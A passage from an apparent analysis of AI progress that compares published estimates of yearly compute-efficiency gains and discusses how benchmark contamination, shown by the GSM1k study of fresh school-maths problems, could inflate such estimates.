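These rates cover different years and different quantities, so they should not be averaged. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses a factor of 3 for algorithms and multiplies it by 1.5 and 2.5 for the other drivers of effective compute, for a total of roughly tenfold a year. *The Closing Window* (2026), which discusses how governments could restrain dangerous AI, cites a range of 3- to 60-fold a year. At the low end, the compute needed for a dangerous model would fall 100-fold in a little over four years, and at the high end in about 13 months. A forecaster's choice between these estimates matters far more than whether the 44-fold figure is corrected to 22-fold.

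### Fresh questions for language models

Image classifiers did not normally train on ImageNet's validation images, but the web text used to train a language model may include a benchmark's test questions and answers. Testing the model on new questions can reveal this, much as ImageNet-V2 tested for tuning to the old images.

Hugh Zhang, Jeff Da and colleagues (2024) ran such a test in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They commissioned GSM1k, a set of new problems matched in style and difficulty to GSM8k, a widely used benchmark of school mathematics. Accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems, and several model families did consistently worse. Models more likely to reproduce GSM8k questions tended to show larger drops, which suggests that they had partly memorised the benchmark. Many leading models showed little sign of overfitting.

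The drops on GSM1k were smaller than the 11 to 14 points on ImageNet-V2, but they could distort an efficiency estimate more, because one model could lose several points while another of similar accuracy lost almost none. Networks with similar scores on the original ImageNet test set lost similar amounts on ImageNet-V2, so comparisons at equal accuracy remained valid.

The results of Mertens and colleagues can be used to estimate how much compute such a difference could represent. On MMLU-Pro, ten times as much compute raises a model's log-odds of answering correctly by 0.79. Suppose newer models score 60% but would score only 52% on fresh questions, while older models' scores are not inflated. Those eight points equal 0.33 in log-odds, the same increase that 2.6 times as much compute would produce, so the 7.5-fold gain would shrink to 2.9-fold. With one point of inflation, the gain would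 be 6.6-fold. The leading models' scores dropped only slightly on GSM1k, which makes the smaller inflation more plausible for them, but this result for school mathematics may not hold for other benchmarks.
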